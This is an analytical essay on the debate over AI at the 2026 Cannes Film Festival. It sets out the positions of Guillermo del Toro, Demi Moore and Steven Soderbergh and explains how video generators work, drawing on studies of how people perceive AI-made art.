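# The dispute over AI at the 2026 Cannes Film Festival

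## The festival, the people and the kinds of AI in dispute

The Cannes Film Festival, an annual gathering of the world's film industry on the French Riviera, held its 79th edition from 12 to 23 May 2026. Artificial intelligence was the most discussed subject off screen. The Mexican director Guillermo del Toro condemned AI in art, while the American actress Demi Moore called fighting it a losing battle. The American director Steven Soderbergh showed a documentary about John Lennon that used AI from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) suggested that this might be remembered as the first Cannes to grapple with the technology, and said that many people were softening their tone.

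### How Cannes works

The Official Selection consists of the films that the festival itself invites. Its best-known part is the Competition, which had 22 films in 2026. The main jury watches all of them and awards the Palme d'Or, the festival's top prize. It also awards the Grand Prix, the Jury Prize and prizes for directing, screenplay, best actress and best actor (Festival de Cannes, 2026).

Most of the Official Selection lies outside the Competition, including two smaller sections, Special Screenings and Cannes Classics. Soderbergh's documentary played in Special Screenings, which is for what the Festival de Cannes' *Catalogue officiel 2025* (2025) calls "more personal expressions". (Film Comment's *Cannes 2026* (2026) placed it in Out of Competition, the section for big releases, but the Festival de Cannes' *From Sex, Lies, and Videotape to John Lennon : The Last Interview* calls it a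 Special Screening.) Del Toro presented a new restoration of his 2006 fantasy "Pan's Labyrinth" in Cannes Classics, which shows restored older films and documentaries about cinema. Neither film could therefore win the Palme d'Or, Moore's jury had no vote on either, and a rule on AI that covered only the Competition would not have applied to Soderbergh's film. Directors' Fortnight and Critics' Week run on the same days, but they choose their own films and are not part of the Official Selection.

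The Marché du Film, the trade market where people sell and finance films and companies show their products, runs alongside the festival. The Marché du Film (2026) counted 16,000 registered participants from 140 countries, including 1,700 buyers, and 600 exhibiting companies. Film Comment notes that many participants spend a week in Cannes without seeing a single Competition title. The people who choose the festival's films have no say in which technology companies exhibit at the market or which producers look for money there. The festival can therefore speak up for human artists in its selection while hosting a busy trade in AI at its market.

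Iris Knobloch and Thierry Frémaux speak for the festival. Knobloch is its president and the first woman in the post. The Festival de Cannes reported that the board re-elected her unanimously for a second three-year term, covering the 2026 to 2028 editions. Frémaux has been general delegate since 2007, according to the Festival de Cannes' *The Festival Today*. He leads the selection of films, and English-language newspapers usually call him the artistic director or the director.

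### The jury and the three main speakers

The South Korean director Park Chan-wook, who made "Old Boy" and "Decision to Leave", chaired the jury of nine. The Festival de Cannes (2026) named the other eight:

- Demi Moore, American actress and producer
- Ruth Negga, Irish-Ethiopian actress and producer
- Laura Wandel, Belgian director and screenwriter
- Chloé Zhao, the Chinese director of "Nomadland" and "Hamnet"
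- Diego Céspedes, Chilean director and screenwriter
- Isaach De Bankolé, Ivorian-American actor
- Paul Laverty, the Scottish screenwriter of two Palme d'Or winners
- Stellan Skarsgård, Swedish actor

Moore became famous with "Ghost", "A Few Good Men" and "Indecent Proposal". She returned to Cannes in 2024 with "The Substance", for which she won a Golden Globe and received an Academy Award nomination. She was one of nine jurors, and when she answered a reporter's question about AI, she spoke for herself rather than for the jury or the festival.

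Del Toro built his reputation on handmade creatures and sets. He directed "The Shape of Water", which won the Academy Award for best picture, and more recently "Frankenstein". "Pan's Labyrinth" received a 22-minute standing ovation at its Cannes premiere, the longest in the festival's history, and later won three Academy Awards. In Coyle's *20 years after a 22-minute ovation* (2026), an interview from the day of the anniversary screening, del Toro recalled that the crew had irrigated the film's forest for months and planted every fern in it. He finds "virtual filmmaking" less interesting because it leaves no room for accidents.

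Soderbergh has a longer history at Cannes than either of them. He won the Palme d'Or in 1989, at 26, with his first feature, "Sex, Lies, and Videotape", and is still the second-youngest director to win it. Since then he has moved between studio hits such as "Ocean's Eleven" and experiments, including films he shot on iPhones. The Lennon film drew so much attention partly because a respected director had taken up a tool that many of his colleagues reject, and had announced it himself.

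### What happened, by date

- 9 April: Knobloch and Frémaux announced the Official Selection in Paris. Knobloch said that the festival was defending freedom of creation "only for human beings". Minutes later, as Film Comment reported, the announcement reached Soderbergh's film.
- 11 May: At a press conference on the eve of the festival, Frémaux sided with the screenwriters, actors and voice actors whose work AI threatens, and called for legislation. According to RTÉ's *Cannes Film Festival opens, grappling with AI and Hollywood* (2026), he also suggested that films might one day carry a label saying that their makers had used no AI. On the same day the festival announced a sponsorship deal with Meta for several years.
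- 12 May: The festival and the market opened. Moore spoke about AI at the jury's press conference. Del Toro presented "Pan's Labyrinth", which the Festival de Cannes' *Cannes Classics 2026* (2026) had scheduled for 2:30 in the afternoon, before the opening ceremony. TheWrap's *Cannes Day 1* (2026) covers both appearances in its report on the day.
- 13 May: Peter Jackson, the director of "The Lord of the Rings" and the recipient of an honorary Palme d'Or, said that AI was "just a special effect" to him.
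- 15 May: "John Lennon: The Last Interview" had its premiere.
- 20 May: The market closed.
- 23 May: Park's jury gave the Palme d'Or to "Fjord", by the Romanian director Cristian Mungiu. The Grand Prix, the second prize, went to Andrey Zvyagintsev's "Minotaur", as TheWrap's *Cannes Film Festival 2026 Winners* (2026) reported.

The Lennon documentary premiered on Friday 15 May at 19:45 in the Agnès Varda theatre, according to the official timetable, the Festival de Cannes' *Horaires des projections* (2026). TheWrap's *'John Lennon: The Last Interview' Review* (2026) also gives Friday. An Associated Press interview, *Steven Soderbergh uses AI in documentary about John Lennon at Cannes* (2026), incorrectly gives Saturday, probably because Soderbergh posed for photographers and talked to the Associated Press that day.

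### Four kinds of AI

People at Cannes used the one word "AI" for several technologies, and some of their disagreements come down to that.

Generative AI is software that produces new images, video, sound or text from a prompt, after training on a large body of existing work. The Lennon documentary uses it for its surreal sequences, which appear where Lennon and Yoko Ono talk about ideas for which no photograph or film exists.

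Assistive AI is the industry's name for AI that alters or organises material people have made. Flawless, which has worked on such tools since 2019, sells software that adjusts an actor's lips to fit a dubbed voice. Its co-chief executive, Scott Mann, told the Associated Press at Cannes that unlicensed generative AI is bad and that people wrongly treat "AI" as a catchall. Mann has a commercial interest in distinguishing assistive from generative AI, and the line between them is technically blurry because a program that redraws a mouth also generates new pixels. The better test is what existed before the program was used. Dubbing software changes a small part of a performance an actor has already given.

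A digital replica is a computer-made likeness of a real performer's face, body or voice. Early in 2026, audiences got a first look at an AI version of Val Kilmer in a new film, which renewed the argument over such replicas. Kilmer, who starred in "The Doors" and "Top Gun", had died in April 2025, and the filmmakers had his family's consent. The Lennon documentary contains no digital replicas, although some early coverage suggested it did. Before the premiere, RTÉ carried a report by the news agency AFP that described "AI-generated video" of Lennon and Ono. The Associated Press, which interviewed Soderbergh after the premiere, found no deepfakes of Lennon in the film, and the voices come from the original 1980 tapes.

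A synthetic performer is an AI-generated character that its makers present as an actor, although it is not a copy of any one real person. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, a young "actress". The Dutch performer and producer Eline Van der Velden introduced her in 2025, causing outrage in the film industry.

Replicas and synthetic performers provoke different complaints. A replica copies a particular person, who can agree or refuse, or whose heirs can, and much of the argument is about whether that consent is real and what it covers. A synthetic performer such as Tilly Norwood has no such person to give consent, and the objection comes from actors in general, who may have lost a part to the character and whose recorded work may have helped train the software. Shortly before the festival, the American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, reached a tentative agreement with the studios that set terms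 for both replicas and synthetic performers.

### How a video model turns a prompt into a clip

Most current video generators are diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise. To train one, developers collect an enormous number of clips with written descriptions and compress each clip into a smaller grid of numbers to reduce the computing needed. They then add random noise to the clips, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that nothing recognisable is left, and have the program estimate what they added. After each estimate, the training procedure slightly adjusts the program's internal settings. The estimates are useless at first, but after a vast number of adjustments the program can make a good guess at what lies under the noise, given the description.

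To make a new clip, the program applies that ability to pure noise. Suppose the user asks for a black rose that turns into a red one, which is close to something Soderbergh requested. One component converts the words into numbers. The program then fills a block covering every frame of the clip with random noise. It estimates which part is noise and which part is rose, removes some of the noise, and repeats this, typically dozens of times. Broad shapes and movements emerge early, and the texture of the petals appears later. Finally, a decoder expands the result into full-size frames. Because the program works on many frames together, the flower at the end can resemble the flower at the beginning.

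The same prompt with different starting noise gives a different clip. Users therefore tend to generate many versions, keep a few and reword the prompt, and much of their work is selection. Soderbergh told the Associated Press that he had struggled to describe what he wanted to see. He valued quickly having something he could respond to.

At the end of 2025, the leading commercial systems, such as Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2, made clips of roughly 8 to 25 seconds with matching speech and sound effects. Editors could join these into longer sequences. By May 2026 the output was good enough to show at Cannes, at least for images that nobody would mistake for reality. Soderbergh estimated that AI made up 10% of his film, or nearly ten of its 97 minutes. Those minutes reminded TheWrap's reviewer of the surreal animation in "Yellow Submarine", but the Associated Press found them "fairly banal".

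Kent Sanderson, the chief executive of the American distributor Bleecker Street, predicted in a panel discussion reported by Newsday that people would probably be able to make something in their basement that looks like a Marvel film "in a couple of years". As of December 2026, that forecast has about a year and a half left to run. The models are presumably at least as capable now as they were at the festival in May, and an opinion of their picture quality formed then may already be out of date.

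### What the three disagree about

Del Toro holds that art has to come from people and that an app cannot make it. Moore holds that AI has arrived and will not be beaten, so people in film would do better to find ways to work with it. Soderbergh holds that filmmakers may use AI when it is the only way or the best way to get an image, but that they owe it to the audience to be open about it. Del Toro is making a claim about what art is, Moore is making a prediction and giving advice, and Soderbergh is proposing a working rule for directors. Someone could accept all three positions up to a point, and the speakers partly agree. Moore also said that nothing could replace the human soul in art (Festival de Cannes, 2026), and Soderbergh thinks that AI will never do most of the jobs that matter on a film. The clearest disagreement is between del Toro and Moore, over whether to resist AI at all.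 On the day Moore spoke of a battle already lost, del Toro attacked people who claim that it is "useless to resist", according to DW's *Cannes moments*.

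## Guillermo del Toro's case that art must be made by people

### What he said on 12 May

Del Toro spoke before and after the screening of "Pan's Labyrinth", and some reports merged the two speeches. The fullest text is in TheWrap's *Cannes* (2026). Del Toro said the film had become more relevant because people now hear that it is useless to resist and that "art can be done with a fucking app". In response, he pointed to the film's heroine, Ofelia, a girl in 1944 Spain who defies her fascist stepfather. He said there is hope if people "can just leave a mark" as she does. He added that they can give to love or to fear, and should "never, never, never give to fear".

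TheWrap places all of these remarks after the film. Bream (2026), who was in the audience, writes in *Original-Cin at Cannes* that before the film began, del Toro spoke about leaving a mark and never choosing fear. The remark about the app was probably part of the introduction too, because it comes just before those words in TheWrap's text. After the film, by Bream's account, del Toro said that film and art had saved his life many times, and added, "And F**K AI!" Bream's order is more credible because she describes two speeches with different content, while TheWrap mentions only one and leaves out the closing remark.

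Accounts of the applause differ. A Chinese film-industry account, 影视风向标 (2026), reported in *当戛纳大骂AI之际，中国影视公司正在驯化这个洪水猛兽* that the closing remark drew 40 seconds of applause and that Frémaux immediately called it the first political manifesto of this year's festival. Bream mentions neither detail. She writes that the applause after the film lasted nearly as long as the record ovation of 2006, and that the line about AI set off more. Her comparison is hard to take literally, because an ovation of around 20 minutes would have been news in itself, and Access Hollywood's *‘Pan’s Labyrinth’ Celebrates 20th Anniversary at Cannes Film Festival* mentions only "lengthy applause". The 40-second figure may well be right, since applause for the remark could have been part of a longer ovation. The comment attributed to Frémaux is more doubtful because the Chinese writer gives no source for it, though Frémaux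 introduced del Toro at the screening and could have said it.

Scott Mann of Flawless, the dubbing-software company, used the same slogan as del Toro. He wore a "Fuck AI" pin on the beach while promoting his tools, according to TheWrap's *AI Surprise in Cannes* (2026). Mann was attacking software that takes actors' likenesses without consent, whereas del Toro opposes generative AI in art even with consent.

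### The film he held up as an example

"Pan's Labyrinth" suited the speech because del Toro had made it against much advice. He told Coyle that he was getting offers to direct Marvel films but chose "the movie no one wanted to finance". A major financier pulled out just after he had moved his family to Spain for the shoot, and forest fires caused more trouble. He gave up his entire salary to finish the film for $19.5 million, according to ¡Hola!'s *Guillermo del Toro is bringing 'Pan's Labyrinth' to Cannes* (2026). At Cannes he called it the second worst filmmaking experience of his life, after "Mimic", the horror film he made with the Weinstein brothers.

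He believes that this kind of trouble shows on the screen. He told Coyle that people "intrinsically know when you've made an effort" and can sense when someone has made a design by hand. Researchers have tested a similar claim about audiences.

The restoration followed the same principle. Technicians worked from the original 35mm negative, and del Toro supervised every stage. In July, at the Comic-Con fan convention in San Diego, he announced a 3D re-release for 9 October and told the crowd his instruction had been "Absolutely no goddamn AI", Mouriquand reported in *Guillermo del Toro*. To turn a flat film into 3D, artists decide how near or far each object in a shot is, then build a slightly shifted picture for the other eye and fill in the gaps that open up behind the objects. Software can now estimate the distances by itself, but del Toro wanted people to do it. "A human made a decision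 of depth," he said. The artists still use computers, so "by hand" here means that a person made each decision, which matters for judging whether del Toro is consistent.

### How his position developed

Del Toro objected to AI art before the current video generators existed. The Mary Sue's *One of Film's Most Beloved Directors* reports that, in an interview for the 2022 release of his "Pinocchio", he called art "an expression of the soul" and said that illustrations made by machines did not interest him. He also quoted the Japanese animator Hayao Miyazaki's phrase "an insult to life itself". Miyazaki had said this in 2016 in response to a demonstration of AI animation that its presenters proposed to use for zombies.

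At the Annecy animation festival in 2023, del Toro was almost relaxed about AI and told people to fear stupidity rather than any kind of intelligence. In a 2025 radio interview, WBHM's *Filmmaker Guillermo del Toro says ‘I'd rather die’ than use generative AI*, he repeated the joke, saying that "natural stupidity" worried him more than the artificial kind. He also said he had given his Victor Frankenstein some of the arrogance of the "tech bros", who create things without considering the consequences. When someone emailed to ask his position on AI, he had replied, "I'd rather die." In an earlier talk at the British Film Institute (BFI), quoted in *I'd Rather Die*, he was more dismissive. He said that AI had shown it could make "semi-compelling screensavers" and that the value of art lay in how much a person would risk to be in its presence.

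Del Toro's statements became more political from late 2025. At the Lumière festival in France, he warned that robbing people of art and emotion leads to "the aesthetics of fascism". At the Gotham Awards in New York that December, he thanked the designers, builders and editors of "Frankenstein", which he said was "willfully made by humans, for humans", and ended with "F–k AI", which he later repeated at Cannes (TheWrap, *Guillermo del Toro Declares ‘F–k AI’ During Gotham Awards Acceptance Speech*). Early in 2026, at an awards event held by the trade paper Variety, he asked why people who call art easy and unimportant "want it so bad". He answered that they want to debase whatever makes people a little more human (Blaze Media, *'Frankenstein' director's AI warning*, 2026). He was milder at the Sundance festival, where he said people call art unimportant because they are afraid of it (Spicer,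 *Guillermo del Toro Returns to the Sundance Film Festival*, 2026).

A month after Cannes, on 15 June, del Toro spoke at a Hollywood dinner that the BFI's American arm gave to celebrate his BFI Fellowship. "We are on the verge of image illiteracy", he said. In his view, images exist "to connect us, to make us feel beauty", not just to be there, and he called the agreement between people and images sacred. IANS's *Guillermo del Toro speaks up on AI and threats to creative freedom* (2026) reported the speech, following Variety.

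Del Toro explained his view most carefully in September, when he answered readers' questions on Reddit. *Guillermo Del Toro On What Artists Lose When Using AI* (Lang, 2026) collects his answers. He concedes that AI can get an artist "to the middle really fast", but says it skips the long stretch of work that produces the best 10%, in which an artist has ideas that nobody would have had without doing the work.

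Del Toro gave the example of the Pale Man, the monster in "Pan's Labyrinth" with eyes in the palms of its hands. His team had sculpted it as an old man with a face. Over several weeks, del Toro happened to see a photograph of a manta ray and the poster for the horror film "Phantasm", and he asked the sculptors to remove the face and then to put the eyes on the hands. He says he could make that connection because he had lived with the creature for a month or two.

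### The argument in steps

Del Toro has never set his view out as a formal argument, but his statements supply one:

1. Art is one person reaching another. This is the point of the June speech, and in May he told film students that art comes from pain and the need to be understood, according to BFI's *Guillermo del Toro's advice for young filmmakers*.
2. To reach someone in this way, an artist has to struggle and choose.
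3. Nobody struggled over a generated image or chose what is in it.
4. A generated image is therefore not art.
5. Artists and audiences should therefore refuse it.

Claim 5 does not follow from claim 4 alone. A bus timetable is not art either, but that is no reason to refuse to read it. Del Toro also needs the premise that people lose something when they accept generated images in place of art, which he believes but argues for separately. He often says that AI pictures are simply bad, too, but that is not part of this argument.

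In his speeches, del Toro claims that AI output is poor, that it is not art whatever its quality, and that using AI harms artists and audiences. Any of these claims could be true while the other two are false, and different evidence bears on each.

### Is AI output poor?

The screensaver remark is a claim about quality, and Seth Rogen made a cruder one at Cannes. Rogen, the Canadian actor and writer, was there with "Tangles", an animated film he helped produce about a woman whose mother has Alzheimer's disease. When the French video outlet Brut (2026) asked him about AI, he said that he did not understand what it was supposed to do, and that every Instagram video announcing the end of Hollywood turned out to be "the most stupid dog shit I've ever seen".

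Judgements like these go out of date quickly. Del Toro compared AI pictures to screensavers before the systems described in the previous section existed, and Rogen was judging from clips he happened to see on his phone. Showing people human and AI work without labels is a better test, and researchers ran several such tests in 2025.

*How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca et al., 2025), a Microsoft study, used an online game in which more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements about whether images were real or AI-generated. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did best with portraits of people and struggled with landscapes.

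In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, van Hees and colleagues (2025) also showed people pairs of artworks, one by a human artist and one by DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022. People asked which they liked better tended to choose the AI picture, even though a separate group could identify the AI picture more often than chance.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared passages of up to 450 words by graduates of creative writing programmes and three leading AI models, all written in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. A panel of 159 readers, some of them experts, judged the passages without knowing who had written which. When the models worked from ordinary prompts, the experts strongly preferred the human writers, with an odds ratio for quality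 of 0.13 (1 would mean no preference, and lower values favour the humans). After the researchers gave one model, ChatGPT, additional training on each author's complete works, the experts preferred its passages, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for closeness to the author's style.

The experts' verdict on ordinary prompting partly supports del Toro, since it looks a lot like his "middle". The reversal counts against him, and against the Indian singer Palash Sen, who told NDTV after the Cannes speech that AI will never write songs that last "till AI's heart is broken". Sen infers that AI's work will be worse because AI has no experience, but in this experiment trained readers preferred a program's writing to that of trained writers. However, the task was imitation, which favors a program trained on the originals, and the human writers were not writing in their own voices. None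 of the three studies used anything as long or as complicated as a film. The models were also weaker than those of late 2026, so people probably couldn't reach 62% now.

These results are evidence about whether AI output is poor and about del Toro's belief that audiences can sense effort. They count against that belief but do not disprove it, because recognising an AI landscape differs from feeling the care in a handmade monster. They cannot settle whether AI output is art. Someone who receives a perfectly forged letter from a friend has not heard from the friend, however moving the letter is, and del Toro would say the same of an AI image. None of these studies told participants which works were AI-made. That information changes how people rate a work, which matters for the argument about disclosure.

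### Is it art, whatever its quality?

Struggle is central to del Toro's case, and much depends on what he means by it. If he means hardship, his own career is a counterexample, because "Mimic" was more miserable to make than "Pan's Labyrinth", which many people think is his best film.

The history of art also gives del Toro's case little support. In 1859 the French poet Charles Baudelaire dismissed photography as a refuge for failed painters, because a camera did in moments what had taken a painter weeks. Photographers eventually won that argument by pointing out that they still decided where to stand, when to press the shutter and which of many frames to print. In 1917 Marcel Duchamp chose a urinal from a plumbing supplier, signed it with an invented name and submitted it to an exhibition, which took almost no work. In 1951 John Cage spent months tossing coins to settle the notes, lengths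 and loudness of his piano piece "Music of Changes", deliberately giving up most of the choices. Museums and concert halls accept both pieces. Apparently an artist can skip the effort, or give up most of the choices, as long as somebody meant something by the result.

Del Toro regrets the lack of accidents in virtual filmmaking, but the random noise in a video generator produces them constantly. A user who keeps a strange result is doing something close to what Cage did. Del Toro could fairly reply that accidents on a film set come from weather, materials and other people, so the director is responding to something real. That is a reason to prefer film sets, but it doesn't show that a generator's accidents are worthless.

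Del Toro's critics point to his own use of computers. Ruimy (2026) argued in *Guillermo del Toro Warns AI Is Leading Us Toward "Cinema Illiteracy"* that del Toro's recent films, including "Frankenstein", contain so much polished computer-generated imagery that AI could have made them, or at least improved them. Even the Pale Man is partly digital. Ivana Baquero, who played Ofelia, told Access Hollywood that during the shoot the eyes were oval pieces of green screen stuck to actor Doug Jones's hands. Effects artists later replace such green areas with an image.

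The charge of hypocrisy is not very convincing. Del Toro describes "Frankenstein" as a film of real, full-size sets and painstaking miniatures, and he prefers physical effects when possible, but he has never claimed to do without computers. When an effects artist puts an eye into a palm, a person decides its size and where it looks. Del Toro told the film students that "the more human hands touch something, the more an object of art it is". By that rule, an artist's work with a mouse can count, while a generator's output counts little or not at all. Peter Jackson, by contrast, called AI just another special effect.

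The story of the Pale Man raises a harder problem for del Toro's case. He looked at something another person had made, said "take out the face", looked at the result and asked for another change. A director using an image generator also describes what they want, looks at the picture that comes back, and rejects it or asks for something different. If del Toro was one of the Pale Man's authors, as he surely was, then giving instructions and choosing among the results can be a way of making art. Darren Aronofsky, who directed "Black Swan" and whose studio makes short films entirely with AI, took roughly this view at a festival symposium, saying, "The reality is, storytelling is my art".

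Working with sculptors differs from using a generator in two ways that matter. First, the sculptors were artists too. They understood what del Toro wanted and could argue with him or suggest something better, so the creature reflects several people's intentions. Second, a generator fills in whatever the director didn't specify with what is most likely, given its training. If a director asks for a black rose and picks one of 50 versions, the idea and the choice are the director's, but nobody decided on the veins in the petals. A photographer doesn't decide on them either, but a photograph records the veins of a real rose.

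Del Toro is most convincing about the other difference, which is time. He needed weeks with the old man's face before he knew that he had to drop it. A director could also spend two months on a generated picture, putting it aside and coming back to it, but a tool that offers dozens of finished-looking pictures in a minute makes it very tempting to stop early. This is a plausible warning about how people will probably use AI, but it does not show that nobody can make art with it.

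Del Toro's argument is weaker when he calls AI an engine for making "permutations of things that are already done" and says that creation means things nobody has ever done, because the Pale Man is itself a combination of existing things. Besides the manta ray and the film poster, del Toro has traced it to a statue of Saint Lucy carrying her eyes on a plate, which he saw as a child in a church in Guadalajara. Festival de Cannes' *Guillermo del Toro opens Cannes Classics* adds that the monster's banquet table comes from Luis Buñuel's "Viridiana". His case would be stronger if it relied on the artist's reasons instead of novelty. Each part of the Pale Man mattered to him, and he combined them because he wanted an image of cruelty under Franco, which distinguishes the monster from a random mixture.

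Rogen's other remark at Cannes is about the act of writing rather than the result, and it holds up better than del Toro's broader claim. He said that anyone whose instinct is to use AI and skip the process should not be a writer, "because then you're not writing", and that a tool that makes him write less does not appeal to him, according to The Express Tribune's *Seth Rogen says writers relying on AI ‘shouldn't be writers’* (2026). This is hard to dispute as a point about the word "writing", just as someone who takes a taxi along the marathon route has not run a marathon. It leaves open whether the resulting script is any good, and it applies poorly to directing, since directors have always relied on other people to make most of what appears on the screen.

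A narrower version of step 4 still holds. A picture that somebody generated from a one-sentence prompt and accepted at once has very little of a person in it, and del Toro is right not to call it art. A film whose director spent months choosing, rejecting and arranging generated images does express something, mostly through the choosing and arranging. How much it expresses has to be judged film by film.

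### Does using AI harm artists and audiences?

Del Toro says that artists lose two things. The first is the process of making art, including the discoveries that come out of it. The American fantasy novelist Brandon Sanderson makes the same point without relying on any claim about quality. In a talk discussed in Newport's *Brandon Sanderson vs. AI Art*, he grants that language models may one day write better books than he does, but says that using them would still miss the point because it treats art only as a product. He wrote his first manuscript, which failed, for the satisfaction of finishing a novel and to learn how to do it. This reason for artists to avoid AI holds however much AI improves, but a reader who simply wants a good novel may not share it. Sanderson partly concedes this when he says that he is happy to drive through tunnels dug by steam drills.

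The other loss is apprenticeship, which does eventually affect the audience. "We are protecting a lineage of art", del Toro said at Comic-Con, adding that it was not about who gets the job. If one generation does not learn the craft, nobody can pass it on to the next. Del Toro could find no specialists in effects makeup in Mexico, so he studied with the American makeup artist Dick Smith, then spent more than a decade designing makeup effects before he became famous as a director. Beginners today might never get the small jobs that start such a career if producers use software instead. Del Toro offers no employment figures to show whether this is happening. The craft could die out if the industry stopped hiring beginners, but a few directors using AI for a few shots will not cause that.

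This claim is hard to reconcile with the one about quality. If AI could make nothing better than screensavers, producers would have little reason to replace anyone with it. The studies of unlabelled work weaken the claim that AI output is poor, but they strengthen the claim that AI threatens artists. Del Toro would have a stronger case if he dropped the insults about quality and said that AI is dangerous because it is good enough to replace artists.

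"Image illiteracy" seems to mean that audiences who see endless pictures made by nobody will stop expecting a picture to mean anything. There is little evidence for this yet. Del Toro's political claim, that calling art unimportant is "always the prelude to fascism", goes too far. Mussolini's government considered film very important and wanted to control it. It launched the Venice Film Festival in 1932 and opened the Cinecittà studios in Rome five years later.

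Whether a director can afford to refuse AI also depends on funding. Ruimy points out that del Toro has had more than $100 million from Netflix for each of his recent passion projects, and that Ted Sarandos, the company's co-chief executive, introduced him at the June dinner. Roger Avary, a filmmaker who has no such backing and is using AI for his next projects, called del Toro's remarks the "last ditch of a desperate critic". A partial reply is that del Toro finished "Pan's Labyrinth" without his salary when he was much less powerful. But that film's $19.5 million budget is still far more than most directors will ever raise, and a director who can't make a film without AI is in a different position from one who can choose between AI and a workshop full of sculptors.

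### The same premise, a different conclusion

Like del Toro, James Gray, the American director of "Paper Tiger", talked about the soul at Cannes. He told the Associated Press that AI is sometimes a helpful tool but will not come close to mirroring the human soul. Moore shares his belief about the soul.

All three accept something like the first step of del Toro's argument, that a machine cannot do what matters most in art, but only he refuses to use AI. Artists might conclude from this step that a machine's pictures are empty and stay away from them. They might equally conclude that the important part of their work is safe and that they can let a machine help with the rest. Which conclusion is right depends on whether artists who use a machine will keep the time, habits and young colleagues that the important part requires, and an argument about the soul cannot settle that. Del Toro thinks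 they will not keep them, and Moore thinks the film industry has no choice but to find out.

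## Demi Moore's case that fighting AI is a losing battle

### Variety's question and Moore's answer

Moore's case comes from one reply to a reporter. At the jury's press conference on 12 May, Variety asked her how AI was affecting the film business and whether there should be more regulation. "Wow, that's a big question," she said. Shafer and Donnelly, in *Demi Moore Says Hollywood Must ‘Find Ways’ to Work With AI*, give the fullest text of what followed. In order, she said that:

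- resisting something creates more resistance, or as she put it, "against-ness breeds against-ness";
- AI is here;
- fighting it is therefore "a battle that we will lose";
- finding ways to work with it is "a more valuable path to take";
- she did not know whether the industry was doing enough to protect itself, but was inclined to say "probably not";
- there are "beautiful aspects" to using AI and there is nothing to fear from it, because true art comes from the soul and nothing technical can recreate that.

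Moore did not name any of the beautiful aspects or say what better protection would look like. When Variety asked whether there should be more regulation, she rephrased the question as "are we doing enough to protect ourselves?" and answered "probably not". Reading that as an answer to Variety's original question would reverse her meaning.

### How "find ways" became "embrace"

Moore did not use the word "embrace" in her answer, but it soon appeared in headlines, including Balaam's *Demi Moore says film industry should embrace the rise of AI*, which called her remarks "bombshell claims", and Netflix Junkie's *Demi Moore Urges Industry to Embrace AI, Not Fight It, at Cannes*. The Lagos Review's *Demi Moore warns Hollywood must embrace AI to avoid losing ‘battle’* departed further from her answer. It presented embracing AI as a way to avoid defeat, whereas Moore had said that the industry would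 lose if it fought AI. People can work with something they do not embrace, as actors' unions do with studios. Balaam and The Lagos Review did report "probably not" further down, so the headlines mostly misled people who read no further.

*Demi Moore Thinks Hollywood Must Find Ways to Work With AI* (TheWrap, 2026) made a more serious error. It placed Moore's warning against "censoring ourselves" directly after "probably not", as if it were part of her answer on AI. She had given that warning earlier in the press conference, when someone asked whether speaking freely about politics could hurt the film business. In TheWrap's order, it reads as though she objected to regulating AI because she considered it censorship. Shafer and Donnelly keep the two answers apart, and their order is more reliable because their own publication asked the question about AI. TheWrap's headline was fairer than its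 text because it included Moore's doubts about protection.

The festival published a shorter version that quotes Moore as saying "fighting it totally is probably a lost cause". This version adds "totally" and "probably", which soften her prediction, and omits her admission about protection. Reuters' *Ahead of Cannes opening, Demi Moore calls fighting AI a losing battle* (2026) has the best short summary, reporting that she urged the industry to work with AI and to protect itself from it.

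No Film School's *Demi Moore and Paul Laverty Clash Over AI at Cannes* reports a clash between the two jurors, but it quotes nothing from Laverty that contradicts Moore's doubts about protection. He spoke after her, about who owns the technology.

### The backlash

Most of the criticism quoted in the news came from unnamed people on social media. Fox News' *Demi Moore sparks ‘fascist propaganda’ backlash at Cannes* took its headline from a single user, who found it wild that Moore had said such a thing while sitting next to Park Chan-wook. Fox quoted two other critics and three supporters, one of whom wrote that "the genie isn't going back in the lamp". MEAWW's *Demi Moore sparks backlash after urging Hollywood to ‘work with AI'* (2026) quoted six more critics. Nine hostile posts are weak evidence of how widespread the anger was. Fox asked Moore for comment but printed no reply.

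Some of the posts raise real objections. One critic quoted by Fox complained that defenders of AI never argue that it is good, only that it is inevitable. This is a little unfair to Moore, who did mention benefits, but her answer relied almost entirely on inevitability. A user quoted by MEAWW said that "it's here" is no reason to help a destructive technology along. Another quoted "a battle we will lose" alongside "there really isn't anything to fear" and sarcastically called them a reasonable pair.

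The A.V. Club's *Demi Moore parrots some AI talking points at Cannes* argued that AI had not taken over Hollywood and that plenty of people wanted the public to think it soon would. It noted that OpenAI had discontinued its Sora video maker, a setback for the company's partnership with Disney. Sora's end shows that a product can fail even with a famous studio's backing, although other companies' generators remained available.

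Whoopi Goldberg, who starred with Moore in "Ghost", gave a milder response on the American talk show "The View". She objected to people telling her she has to "lean in", but expects to use AI eventually, "in my own time", according to *Hollywood star Whoopi Goldberg reveals where she stands on AI*. Goldberg accepts Moore's prediction, at least for herself, and resists only the pace. People who expect AI to win may still have good reason to slow it down, since a few extra years can give an older makeup artist time to retire or a younger one time to retrain.

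### The argument, premise by premise

With the reassurance about the soul set aside for now, Moore's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. AI is already here.
2. Resisting it makes the opposition stronger.
3. The film industry would therefore lose a fight against AI.
4. Nobody should fight a losing battle when there is something better to do.
5. Working with AI is better.
6. The industry should therefore look for ways to work with AI.

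AI is already here, as Moore says, but that does little to show that fighting it would fail. CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, were in refrigerators and spray cans all over the world when governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and companies have since stopped making nearly all of them. AI would be harder to phase out. A small number of large companies made CFCs, and they could develop substitutes, whereas a video generator is a file that people can copy. Tencent and Alibaba, two Chinese technology companies, released generators in 2024 and 2025 that anyone can download, and nobody can now recall every copy. Moore is therefore probably right that a fight to abolish AI would fail, but the reasons are that software spreads easily and many people want it, which she didn't mention.

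Moore's saying that "against-ness breeds against-ness" describes how people react to opposition, and it may be good advice for a quarrel between colleagues. AI programs do not react this way, but the companies that sell or use them might. For how those companies respond to opposition, the record of Hollywood's labour disputes is better evidence than a proverb.

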